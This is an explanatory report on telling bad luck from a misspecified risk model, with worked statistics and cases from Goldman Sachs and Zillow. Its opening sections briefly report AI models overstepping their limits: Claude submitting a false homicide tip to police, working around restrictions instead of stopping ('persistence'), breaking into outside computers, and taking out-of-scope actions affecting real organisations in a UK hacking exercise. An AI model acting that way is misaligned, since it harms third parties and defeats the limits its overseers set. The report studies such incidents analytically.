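# Bad luck or a bad model: how the cause of an AI failure is judged

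## What it means to blame chance or the model

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something its makers expected it almost never to do, they have to judge the cause before they can decide how to respond. The failure may be bad luck, meaning an outcome that a correct estimate had already allowed for and that was bound to happen sooner or later. Or the estimate may have been wrong, in which case more failures of the same kind are probably on the way. A company can reasonably leave the system alone after bad luck, but if the estimate was wrong, it has to measure again and perhaps retrain the system or withdraw it. Banks and operators of particle accelerators face the same problem, and most of the tools for dealing with it are older than the AI systems people now apply them to.

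A case from 2026 shows the choice between blaming chance and blaming the model. On July 18, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which was on a police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a case. The police learned of the tip only in October, when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, where it had gone to spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases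 as "minimal".

Suppose someone at the company had earlier put the chance of such a submission at one in a million runs, where a run is one execution of a task from start to finish. If that estimate was right and the July 18 run was the one in a million, the failure was a *rare draw*, one to which a correct estimate had already given a small probability. But Claude may instead submit such forms quite readily whenever a page prompts it to, in which case the estimate was wrong. This is *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed account of the failures and the process that produces them. Anthropic's explanation leans towards a standing tendency. The company described most of the actions in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training to make them less likely.

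People use the word "model" for two things. Claude is a model in the sense of a trained AI system, which we can call the *system*. The figure of one in a million is part of a model in the sense of a description of how often, and in what conditions, Claude fails, which we can call the *risk model*. A poor system can have an excellent risk model, as when a chatbot gets a third of its answers wrong and its makers say so. The dangerous case is a good system with a poor risk model, where failures are rare but ten times as common as anyone believes.

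### Why the same system passes and fails

A language model writes by sampling: at each step it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next, and the software around it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Occasionally it draws an unlikely one. An *agent*, a language model connected to tools for things like sending email and running code, may go through hundreds of these draws in one task, and an early draw changes the input for all the later ones.

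*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents in simulated offices for a working day and ran every task three times. In one task, the agent was a television programming director whose schedule change displaced an advertiser's show. Given the same assignment each time, the best agent tested passed every check on one run, but on the other two it offered the advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not yet approved.

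On the tasks with three graded runs, that agent had a single-run success rate of 68.2%. It succeeded at least once on 84.0% of the tasks and every time on 50.0%. If every task had carried the same 68.2% chance, the agent would have solved about 97% of them at least once and only 32% every time. The real figures are closer together, so its chance of success must vary by task. It reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others (it failed 16% in all three runs), while on the remaining 34% the result depends on the run.

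An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that does. It is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. An agent that always passes half its tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while an agent that passes every task half the time scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but only with the first can a tester who finds a failure expect to see it again on the next run.

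Results also vary for reasons other than sampling. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten. It traces such gaps to randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's approach. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes many failures of otherwise capable agents to random errors in choosing tools, which compound over a long task. If each of 50 independent steps has a 1% chance of a slip, 39% of runs will contain at least one.

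So a sampling system can fail by chance, but that alone does not excuse the failure. Calling the failure a random draw doesn't help anyone tell whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a thousand, because the system draws at random in both cases. The size of the chance matters, and investigators sometimes estimate it by *replay*, running the system again from a saved point in the incident, as with Claude's break-ins into outside computers in 2026. A failure can also be unacceptable when the estimated rate is correct. A system that fails once in a million runs, and performs a billion runs a year, fails a thousand times a year, as its risk model predicts.

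### Weighing one rate against another

A failure counts against a risk model only so far as some rival account makes the failure more probable. The measure of this is the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the observed failures under the rival, divided by their probability under the original claim. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form when one writes it in odds:

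odds on the rival after the evidence = odds on the rival before it × likelihood ratio

An engineer might compare a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 runs with a rival rate of 1 in 100,000. Before any failure, the engineer gives the rival rate a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. The system then completes 100,000 runs. This is the *exposure*, the number of times the failure could have happened. Over this exposure, the expected number of failures is 0.1 at the claimed rate and 1 at the rival rate. If runs are independent and failures are rare, the probability of exactly *k* failures when *m* are expected is very nearly e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*! (the Poisson formula).

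| Failures in 100,000 runs | Probability if the claim is right | Probability if the rival is right | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the rival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.41 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.0905 | 0.368 | 4.07 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.184 | 40.7 | 82% |

With exactly one failure, the odds for the rival become 4.07 to 9, a probability of about 31%. That is triple its starting probability, but the rival is still the less likely of the two. An engineer would be right to answer "probably bad luck" at this point but wrong to see no cause for concern. A second failure multiplies the odds by ten and raises the rival's probability to about 82%. As the top row shows, a hundred thousand runs without a failure only lower it from 10% to 4%.

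Two people can accept this arithmetic and still disagree because they started with different odds. If the engineer had initially given the rival a 1% chance, one failure would have raised it to about 4% and two to about 29%. Starting from 50%, the figures are 80% and 98%. An argument over whether a single failure was bad luck is therefore often an argument about how much the risk model deserved to be trusted beforehand. The figures for two failures also depend on the runs being independent. If one faulty configuration caused both failures, the second is much weaker evidence than the table shows. Statisticians have formal specification tests for forecasting models with a long record of errors, such as those behind the losses at Goldman Sachs in 2007 and Zillow in 2021, but a rare failure usually provides much less data.

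### The argument behind a tiny number

How much trust does a risk model deserve? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answered this for catastrophes with very small estimated probabilities. Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The figure holds on the condition that the report's argument is sound, and the report cannot vouch for that itself. Write X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

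P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and that even with a flaw the disaster has only a one-in-a-thousand chance. The second term then comes to one in a million, and the total is a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the risk lies in the possibility that the report is wrong.

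If the disaster happens, the odds are about a thousand to one that the argument had a flaw, because the first term contributed about one in a billion to the disaster's probability and the second contributed one in a million. If a report's argument implies that the event is impossible, so that P(X | A) is zero, a single occurrence refutes the argument, however confident everyone was.

The weak point of this inference is P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it for particle accelerators. If it is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the two terms are about equal, and after a disaster the argument is about as likely to be sound as flawed. For AI systems, the value is probably seldom that small. If an argument that an agent will not submit a form is mistaken, the agent submits forms at some ordinary frequency.

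Retractions of biomedical papers offer one way to check whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues found a raw retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000, which rose to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 after a statistical correction for the uneven scrutiny that journals receive. They treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also divide errors into those of theory, modelling and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody then knew of radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had adequate theory, but their modelling left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In a long argument, calculation errors alone can invalidate the conclusion. One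 safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven needed about 30 steps to reach a bound of two in a billion per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. It objects that the estimate is far smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong. In AI, developers set out the grounds for releasing a system in a *safety case*, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that confidence in such an argument can fall towards zero when it depends on many independent claims all being true. With twenty claims, each held at 95% confidence,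 confidence in the whole argument is only 36%. This does not show that the system is dangerous, since it may be safe for reasons other than those in its safety case.

If the argument behind a middling risk estimate is flawed, the true risk could as easily be lower than the estimate as higher. But when the estimate is below one in a billion, nearly every alternative is higher. No argument is ever certain, but Ord and colleagues reply that a small estimate can still be believed, because independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the doubt. All of them would have to fail together. They also recommend that analysts check an estimate against smaller and more common accidents where it makes predictions about them. This advice is more useful for AI, because milder failures with the same cause as a serious one, or *precursors*, can discredit a risk model before the serious failure happens.

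### Ways to misjudge a failure

Any event is extremely improbable if it is described in enough detail. The chance that Claude would send a tip about that particular murder on that particular day is tiny under every account of the system, so the low probability doesn't count against any of them. A fair comparison uses a class of failure, such as sensitive forms submitted in error, but it becomes misleading if the investigator defines the class to fit the event after seeing it. Suppose a company tracks 100 independent kinds of failure, each with a 1% chance of appearing in a given month. The company has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them that month. A reviewer who tests only the one that appeared will therefore report a 1-in-100 surprise in most months.

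It is easy to make the same mistake with the rival rate. In the worked example, 1 in 100,000 is the rate that best fits one failure in 100,000 runs. An engineer who had this rate in mind before seeing the result may give it the full 10%, but one who picked it because it fitted should spread that 10% over all the rates that different results would have suggested.

Even the choice of which run to examine can mislead. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated runs of 50 benchmark tasks that already had recorded scores. Depending on the agent, results varied between runs on 18% to 46% of the tasks. The repeats tended to be worse than the recorded run if it had succeeded, and better if it had failed. An incident that draws attention because it went badly is likely to be an unlucky run, so a second try will probably go somewhat better even if nobody has fixed anything.

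Not knowing the number of runs does more damage than either. With the claimed rate, the rival and the 10% from the example unchanged, a single failure puts the probability of the rival at about 50% if there were 10,000 runs, 31% if there were 100,000, and about 0.01% if there were a million, because the rival rate would have produced around ten failures by then. The same incident can therefore be evidence against the risk model or for it, and people outside the company seldom know the number of runs. People inside may not know it either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts how a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a set with internet access, after which the company widened the search to about 481 million.

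The count must also cover the right occasions. For the Philadelphia tip, these are the pages with a sensitive form that Claude was able to send, rather than all of Claude's runs or all the random webpages. Tests sometimes supply such a count directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave to the model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That rate is high enough to rule out one in a million under those conditions without Bayes' rule.

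People also judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and monetary gambles to participants, together with the results, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. Participants rated the thinking as better when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20 and found the effect again.

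Outcomes should still count for something. Participants in the experiments learned nothing new about the odds from the result, but reviewers of an AI failure usually do, because nobody knew the failure rate for certain. The likelihood ratio determines how far they should revise their view, and outcome bias is any revision beyond that. If one failure justifies raising the probability of the rival hypothesis from 10% to 31%, a reviewer who jumps to certainty because the failure hurt someone is biased, since the harm affects how much the failure matters and not how often it happens. Releasing the system may also have been a sound decision on the evidence available at the time, even if the rival later proves correct. The bias works in the other direction too, but people notice it less because they seldom review a reckless release that happens to go well.

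### When the old rate no longer applies

A failure may also be due to a change in conditions, rather than to chance or a bad estimate. The claimed rate may have been right when it was measured but no longer hold. Rabanser and colleagues treat this under *robustness*, which is whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly when conditions depart from normal. They measure it by comparing an agent's accuracy before and after a disturbance. Some of the disturbances would be trivial to a human reader, such as a database returning its columns in a different order.

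Many failures have a *trigger condition*, a circumstance in which they become likely, and a *conditional failure rate*, the frequency of failure when that circumstance is present. If the failure occurs only under the trigger, the overall rate is the conditional rate multiplied by the share of runs in which the trigger appears. For example, if a system fails in one of every five runs that meet the trigger, and one run in 200,000 meets it, the overall rate is one in a million. If a new product then uses the system on the open web, where one run in 1,000 meets the trigger, the overall rate rises to one in 5,000, even though the system has not changed.

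Whether to call this misspecification depends partly on what the makers claimed. A rate stated for office documents is not false because it does not hold on the open web, but a company that relied on it there was using the wrong risk model. Whichever label applies, retraining may lower the conditional rate, while restricting where the system runs lowers the share of runs that meet the trigger and can often be done the same day.

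Pooled figures hide such a change. Suppose a system completes 900,000 runs without a failure, receives a software update, and then fails twice in the next 100,000 runs. If the claimed failure rate of one in a million is correct, the probability of two or more failures is 26% over the whole million runs, which is unremarkable, but only about 0.5% over the last 100,000. The danger of choosing the test afterwards applies here too, because a million runs contain ten stretches of that length, and the chance that at least one of them has two or more failures is nearly 5%. The 0.5% figure is right only if the investigator had a reason to divide the record at that point before looking at where the failures fell. The date of the update in the release log is such a reason.

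## Goldman Sachs in 2007 and Zillow in 2021: testing a forecasting model after losses

By August 2007, one of Goldman Sachs's main hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures the usual size of a daily gain or loss, so Viniar was in effect describing the losses as extraordinarily bad luck.

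In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare a 25-sigma loss would be if daily losses followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, and a year had 250 trading days. Under these assumptions, a loss of at least 2 sigma occurs about one day in 44, and one of at least 5 sigma about once in 14,000 years. The expected wait for an 8-sigma loss is far longer than the age of the universe, and for a 25-sigma loss it is about 1.3 × 10^135 years. Commentators at the time had put the figure at 100,000 years. Dowd and colleagues suggested winning the British national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row as a better comparison.

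Odds this small are strong evidence against the risk model that produced them. The argument of Ord and colleagues about tiny probabilities applies especially well here, because the chance that Goldman had assumed the wrong distribution was surely far greater than the chance of such a loss if the bell curve was right. One alternative is Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles the bell curve in the middle but gives extreme values much more probability. Under this distribution, a 25-sigma loss occurs on about one day in 74,000, or once in 300 years of trading. That makes the loss more than 10^132 times as likely as it is under the bell curve, a ratio large enough to outweigh any reasonable prior confidence in the bell curve.

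Dowd and colleagues considered heavier tails as a defence of the banks and called the point true but irrelevant, because an event can become a hundred orders of magnitude more probable and still be practically impossible. That holds for slightly heavier tails but not for the *t* distribution above, under which the event is only very unusual. The defence still fails, because a bank that had believed in the heavier tail would have planned for larger losses. The heavier tail also doesn't explain "several days in a row", since two such losses in a row would occur only once in about 22 million years if days are independent.

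The estimate of sigma may also have been too low. Risk models estimate sigma from past market behaviour, so a calm period yields a small one. If the true value was ten times the estimate, a "25-sigma" loss was really a 2.5-sigma loss, which is expected about one day in 161. Salmon (2007), in *One Question for David Viniar*, objected at the time that markets had been volatile but not outrageously so, which suggests that the losses looked so extreme because of how Goldman measured them. Khandani and Lo cite press reports that some of the most consistently profitable funds that trade by mathematical rules also lost between 5% and 30% that month. When similar funds lose money in the same few days, a shared cause is much more plausible than separate bad luck. Viniar later said that the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be", in effect conceding that the risk model needed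 changing.

At least two partners of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had already made this excuse after it collapsed in 1998, calling the loss a 10-sigma event, according to Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). Taleb answers with what he calls Wittgenstein's ruler: someone who measures a table with an unreliable ruler is also using the table to measure the ruler. A 10-sigma loss is about 3 × 10^19 times more probable under the *t* distribution, which has heavier tails, than under the bell curve. Even someone who had thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the *t* distribution was right should have abandoned the bell curve after that one loss.

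### Value at risk and the three zones

A single day's loss can show that a risk model is wrong if the model gave a loss that large almost no chance of happening. Ordinary losses provide evidence more slowly, and bank supervisors have long had rules for interpreting it. The rules concern *value at risk*, an estimate of the amount that a bank's losses should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank puts its one-day value at risk at $10 million with 99% coverage, it expects to lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. *Backtesting* compares the actual number of exceptions with the expected number.

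The Basle (now Basel) Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out how supervisors should do this in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which it now lists as superseded. Every quarter, supervisors were to count a bank's exceptions over the latest 250 trading days. At 99% coverage, the bank should have 2.5 on average. The count placed the bank in a green, yellow or red zone. The capital it had to hold was based on its value at risk times a multiplier, normally three, which a high count could raise.

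| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Added to the multiplier | Probability if coverage is 99% | Probability if coverage is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

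A supervisor who objects at five exceptions will wrongly flag a correct risk model 10.8% of the time. A model with only 98% coverage, which produces twice as many exceptions as it should, will still pass 43.9% of the time. Waiting for seven exceptions cuts false alarms to 1.4%, but the 98% model then passes 76.4% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both errors low, so it used three zones. The red zone starts at so many exceptions that a correct model almost never falls in it, but many bad models also stay out. Even a model with 95% coverage, which produces five times as many exceptions as it should, avoids the red zone 19.5% of the time.

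These small differences in coverage matter because, under the bell curve, a bank can understate its risk by about a fifth and still cover 97% of its days. Covering 99% of days requires a figure of 2.33 standard deviations, while covering 97% requires only 1.88.

In the yellow zone, the burden of proof is on the bank to show that its risk model is sound. The Committee lists explanations a bank might offer and tells supervisors how to respond to each. If the bank's systems misreport its positions or calculate volatility wrongly, the supervisor should raise the multiplier and make sure the bank reviews the model. In severe cases, the supervisor should consider forbidding the bank from using the model. If the model is merely imprecise about some holdings, the supervisor should raise the multiplier when the bank is more prone to this problem than other banks. A loss caused by trading during the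 day need not count against the model, though the supervisor should still consider raising the multiplier.

The remaining explanation is bad luck, or a market that moved in a way the model did not predict. The Committee writes that it has "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", and it accepts that even an accurate model will have some exceptions. But it puts three causes under this heading: a rare chance outcome, volatility much higher than the model predicted, and markets that did not move together as the model assumed. The last two are mismatches between the model and the market, and Goldman's losses looked like these. The Committee is lenient because nearly every model would miss a sudden burst of volatility. This may excuse the bank, but the model will still underestimate tomorrow's risk until somebody updates it.

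The Committee came close to saying so when it discussed the red zone. It said that ten exceptions should almost automatically raise a bank's multiplier, but it allowed a possible exemption when market conditions had undergone a major shift. The exceptions would then all have one cause, and the supervisor might only require the bank to update its model as quickly as possible. The Committee wanted to reserve this exemption for the most extraordinary circumstances, presumably because every bank with ten exceptions would otherwise ask for it.

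Counting exceptions also leaves out the size of each loss. Suppose a bank has 25-sigma losses on four days and no other exceptions that year. Each loss is more than ten times its value at risk, but four exceptions still put the bank in the green zone. The Committee tells supervisors to worry more about losses far beyond the estimate, but only as one factor to weigh when a bank is in the yellow zone.

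### Kupiec's test and Christoffersen's test

The economist Paul Kupiec published a test in 1995 that turns the count into a single statistic and works for any claimed rate and any number of days. Suppose there are *x* exceptions in *n* days, and the risk model gives each day a probability *p* of being one. If days are independent, the probability of the observed sequence is

L(*p*) = *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*)

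The rate that makes this probability largest is the observed share of exceptions, *q* = *x*/*n*. Kupiec's statistic is twice the natural logarithm of L(*q*) divided by L(*p*), which works out as

LR = 2 × [*x* ln(*q*/*p*) + (*n* − *x*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

When the claimed rate is correct and there are plenty of data, this quantity follows a known distribution (chi-squared with one degree of freedom) and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For 7 exceptions in 250 days and a claimed rate of 1%, *q* is 2.8% and

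LR = 2 × [7 ln(2.8) + 243 ln(0.972/0.990)] = 2 × (7.21 − 4.46) = 5.50

This is above 3.84, so the risk model fails the test. The underlying likelihood ratio of about 16 exaggerates the evidence, because 2.8% is the rate that fits the record best. The 3.84 threshold allows for this by requiring a ratio of at least 6.8.

With so few exceptions, the true false alarm rate of Kupiec's test differs from the nominal 5%. Over 250 days, a bank fails the test if it has seven or more exceptions, but also if it has none, because zero gives a statistic of 5.03. A correct risk model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years, so the true false alarm rate is about 9.5%, and most false alarms wrongly suggest that the model is too cautious. A model with 98% coverage, which has twice as many exceptions as it should, fails only about 24% of the time. Over 1,000 days, or four years, it fails about 78% of the time, but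 few people want to wait that long to discover the problem.

Kupiec's test gives the same result whether exceptions are scattered through the year or fall in a single week. Peter Christoffersen's test, published in 1998, checks for the simplest kind of clustering. It compares the share of ordinary days followed by an exception with the share of exception days followed by another exception. If exceptions are independent, the two shares should be about equal. The statistic is again twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, here comparing a model that has a separate probability for each case with one that has a single probability for all days. The 5% threshold is again 3.84.

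The bank with four bad days passes the Kupiec test comfortably, with a statistic of only 0.77. If the four days are consecutive, an exception follows one of the 245 ordinary days but three of the four exceptions, and Christoffersen's statistic is 23.5. If the days are scattered, it is 0.13. Losses "several days in a row", as Viniar described them, were therefore evidence against the risk model regardless of their 25-sigma size. Analysts often add the two statistics to test the rate and the clustering together, with a threshold of 5.99.

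The test only compares neighbouring days, so it can miss a cluster. Four exceptions on alternate days are a cluster, but they get the same score, 0.13, as four scattered through the year. Finding a cluster also doesn't establish its cause, which may be a change in market conditions or one bad position that the bank held for four days.

Neither test is specific to banking. If a company claims that its AI agent fails 1% of a certain kind of task, an engineer can count tasks instead of days, and 7 failures in 250 will cast the same doubt on the claim. If the tasks are in date order, Christoffersen's test can show whether failures cluster, as they might after a faulty update. A company can also run thousands of tasks in the time it takes a bank to get one daily result, but this advantage disappears when the claimed failure rate is tiny. At one failure in a million runs, the company would need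 2.5 million runs to expect 2.5 failures, the number a bank with a correct risk model expects in a year. Rates that low need other methods, such as extreme value theory.

### Zillow's homes

The property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business made cash offers based on an algorithm's valuations, renovated the homes and resold them. On November 2, 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and forecast another $240 million to $265 million in losses the next quarter (Zillow, 2021). In the third quarter it had bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

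Carlson (2021) notes in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles* that American house prices had risen nearly 20% in the year to August, the largest annual rise in the history of the index he cites, so the market had not crashed. Zillow's account of its troubles had also changed. When it paused its purchases in mid-October, it blamed a labour shortage, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that it soon became clear the company had misread the market and overpaid.

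Zillow (2021) said on its earnings call that its business needed to forecast home prices three to six months ahead, and that it had aimed to keep its average result per home within 2% of breaking even. It made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. In this report's terms, the pricing algorithm was the system, and the failed assumption that results would stay within 2% of breaking even was the risk model.

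If the company had meant the 2% band to contain 95% of its quarterly results, and those results followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 1%. The results for the two quarters would then be more than five standard deviations out, in opposite directions, within half a year. As with Goldman, the sensible conclusion is that the band was wrong.

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, told investors that the company could have blamed "black swan" events (rare shocks that nobody foresees), adjusted its models and carried on. There had been a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and an unprecedented rise in prices. But he said it would be naive to assume that nothing similar would happen again. When Zillow included larger price swings in its plans, it found that the home-buying business, at the size it needed for steady profits, would probably endanger the whole company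 at some point. Barton thought Zillow could fix its forecasting in most markets, but the company closed the business because, under the corrected risk model, it needed more capital than Zillow was willing to risk.

### Tests on forecast errors

The band was too narrow, but that does not explain why the forecasts missed. Statisticians start with the forecast error, the actual price minus the forecast. If a forecaster tries to predict the average outcome and uses the available information well, the errors should average zero and should not be predictable from anything known when the forecast was made.

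An analyst can test whether a model's errors centre on zero by dividing the average error by its standard error. Suppose 400 homes sell for an average of 1% less than forecast, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 8%. If the errors are independent, the standard error is 8%/√400 = 0.4%, and the ratio of 2.5 is enough to reject a centre of zero at the usual 5% level. But the same market surprises affect all homes sold in the same months. If the errors of any two homes have a correlation of only 0.1, the 400 sales provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones, so the standard error rises to about 2.6% and the ratio falls to 0.4.

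Forecasts can also pass the centring test when they are plainly defective. Zillow's results of plus 5.76% and about minus 6% almost cancel out. These results include costs as well as price errors, and two quarters are a very small sample, but the chief financial officer, Allen Parker, gave an explanation that fits the pattern. He said that the company's forecasting did not keep up with the acceleration in house prices in the first half of 2021. In the second half, prices rose much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had agreed to pay more than it could expect to recover. An analyst asked whether the problem was the forecasts or swings in the market itself, and was told that it was the forecasts.

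Forecasts that lag in this way produce errors with a pattern. For example, a forecaster might always expect next quarter's price growth to equal this quarter's. If growth rises by one percentage point a quarter for four quarters, then falls by one point a quarter for four more, the errors are +1 four times and then −1 four times. They average zero, but after the first quarter, each error has the same sign as the previous one in six cases out of seven. An analyst can look for this pattern by regressing each error on facts known at the time of the forecast, such as recent price growth and earlier errors. For a six-month forecast, the only errors known by then are from forecasts made at least six months earlier. More recent forecasts cover some of the same months as the new one, so their errors can be correlated with its error even if the forecaster does everything right.

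This test is much weaker when the record is short. Seven coin tosses would match the pattern at least six times about 6% of the time, and Zillow Offers existed for only three and a half years. Homes in different cities add some evidence, but if prices rise and slow together nationally, they add less than the same number of independent cases would. Forecasts can also pass both tests and still be too uncertain to trade on. Errors that centred on zero and followed no pattern would have ruined a plan built on a band of 2% if their standard deviation was 6%.

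### The homes Zillow bought and the homes it did not

A pricing algorithm can be right on average and still lose money because of *adverse selection*. Owners know things about their homes that the algorithm doesn't, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour, so they tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low. Suppose valuations centre on the true price with a standard deviation of 5%, and every owner knows the true price and accepts any offer above it. The buyer will then overpay by an average of 4% on the homes it buys. That is twice the margin Zillow had allowed itself, though it is an extreme case, because real sellers are less well informed and many will accept less for a quick sale.

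Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer took it. This leaves plenty of room for selection, but it doesn't show that the sellers who accepted were the ones with overvalued homes. A test that the economist Jerry Hausman published in 1978 can distinguish the two situations. It compares two estimates of the same quantity. One is more precise but relies on a doubtful assumption, while the other is less precise but holds up without it. If the assumption is true, the estimates should differ only by chance. The statistic is

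H = (difference between the estimates)² / (variance of the less precise estimate − variance of the more precise one)

and the 5% threshold is once more 3.84. Subtracting the variances looks odd, since the variance of a difference is usually a sum. It is correct here because the precise estimate already makes the best possible use of the data when the assumption holds, which leaves it uncorrelated with the difference.

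Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm valued 10,000 homes, of which Zillow bought 1,000 and the rest sold on the open market. If an owner's acceptance had nothing to do with the algorithm's error, which is doubtful, all 10,000 homes can be used to estimate the average error on the homes Zillow bought. Sale prices fell short of the valuations by an average of 0.4% across all the homes and 1.2% among the 1,000 purchases, with a standard deviation of 8% for individual homes. The variances of these averages are 0.0064 for the full set and 0.064 for the purchases, in squared percentage points, so H = 0.8² / 0.0576 = 11.1. The analyst should conclude that the purchased homes were different, probably because of selection. A surprise that affects the whole market does not invalidate the comparison, because it shifts both averages by about the same amount.

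The test cannot detect an error that both estimates share. If the algorithm overvalues every home by 5%, whether or not Zillow buys it, the estimates agree and H is close to zero. So a small H is not evidence that the valuations were right, and if Zillow bought few homes, it may not be good evidence against selection either.

Another possible cause of the losses is that people overruled the algorithm. Investors sued Zillow, and Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition reprints a trial judge's summary of their complaint. They alleged that Project Ketchup, a programme meant to help Zillow catch up with its competitors, let managers add "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's price, and that purchases then more than doubled in a single quarter. Jaeger's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), which gives the investors' side in full, says that Zillow's offers had been losing to its rivals'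 and that Zillow told investors better pricing models explained the surge in purchases, when the real reason was overpayment. The brief also notes that the pricing error Zillow reported, up to 7%, was about the same as the overlays. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because 7% was the largest overlay, while Zillow's 5% to 7% was an expected average loss per home.

If the investors are right, much of the blame belongs to the algorithm's users rather than the algorithm. Comparing resale prices with the algorithm's valuations before any overlay would test this. If those valuations were about right, the overlays caused the loss, and retraining the algorithm would not have helped. If they were also too high, the algorithm was partly at fault.

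Rivals' behaviour is some evidence against blaming the market. When Zillow paused its purchases in October 2021, its competitors announced that they were still buying, according to Jaeger. If the market had become impossible to forecast, other companies making cash offers for homes would have had reason to stop too. But a company can stay open while losing money, and a rival with the same weakness may have bought fewer homes at the wrong moment. Zillow's earlier losses to competing bids are consistent with more than one explanation. An algorithm that lagged behind rising prices, as Parker described, would be expected to make offers that were too low, but losing those homes also gave managers a motive to override it.

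No court has decided between these explanations. In September 2025 a federal appeals court wrote that Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired", but it was ruling only on whether investors could sue as a group. In its reply to the investors' brief, Zillow (2026) accused them of misstating the evidence. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the trial court approves the settlement, the trial scheduled for September 2027 will not take place, and no jury will decide whether the algorithm or the managers set the wrong prices.

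### Checking more than the average

A model can get an average right even when its assumptions are wrong. The information matrix test, which the econometrician Halbert White published in 1982, is a general way to detect this. A statistical model gives each observation a probability that depends on some unknown number, such as a failure rate. We can calculate how much information the data contain about that number in two ways. One uses the curvature of the logarithm of the probability around its peak, and the other uses how much the slope of that logarithm varies between observations. The two calculations agree on average if the model is correctly specified, so a large gap between them is evidence of misspecification.

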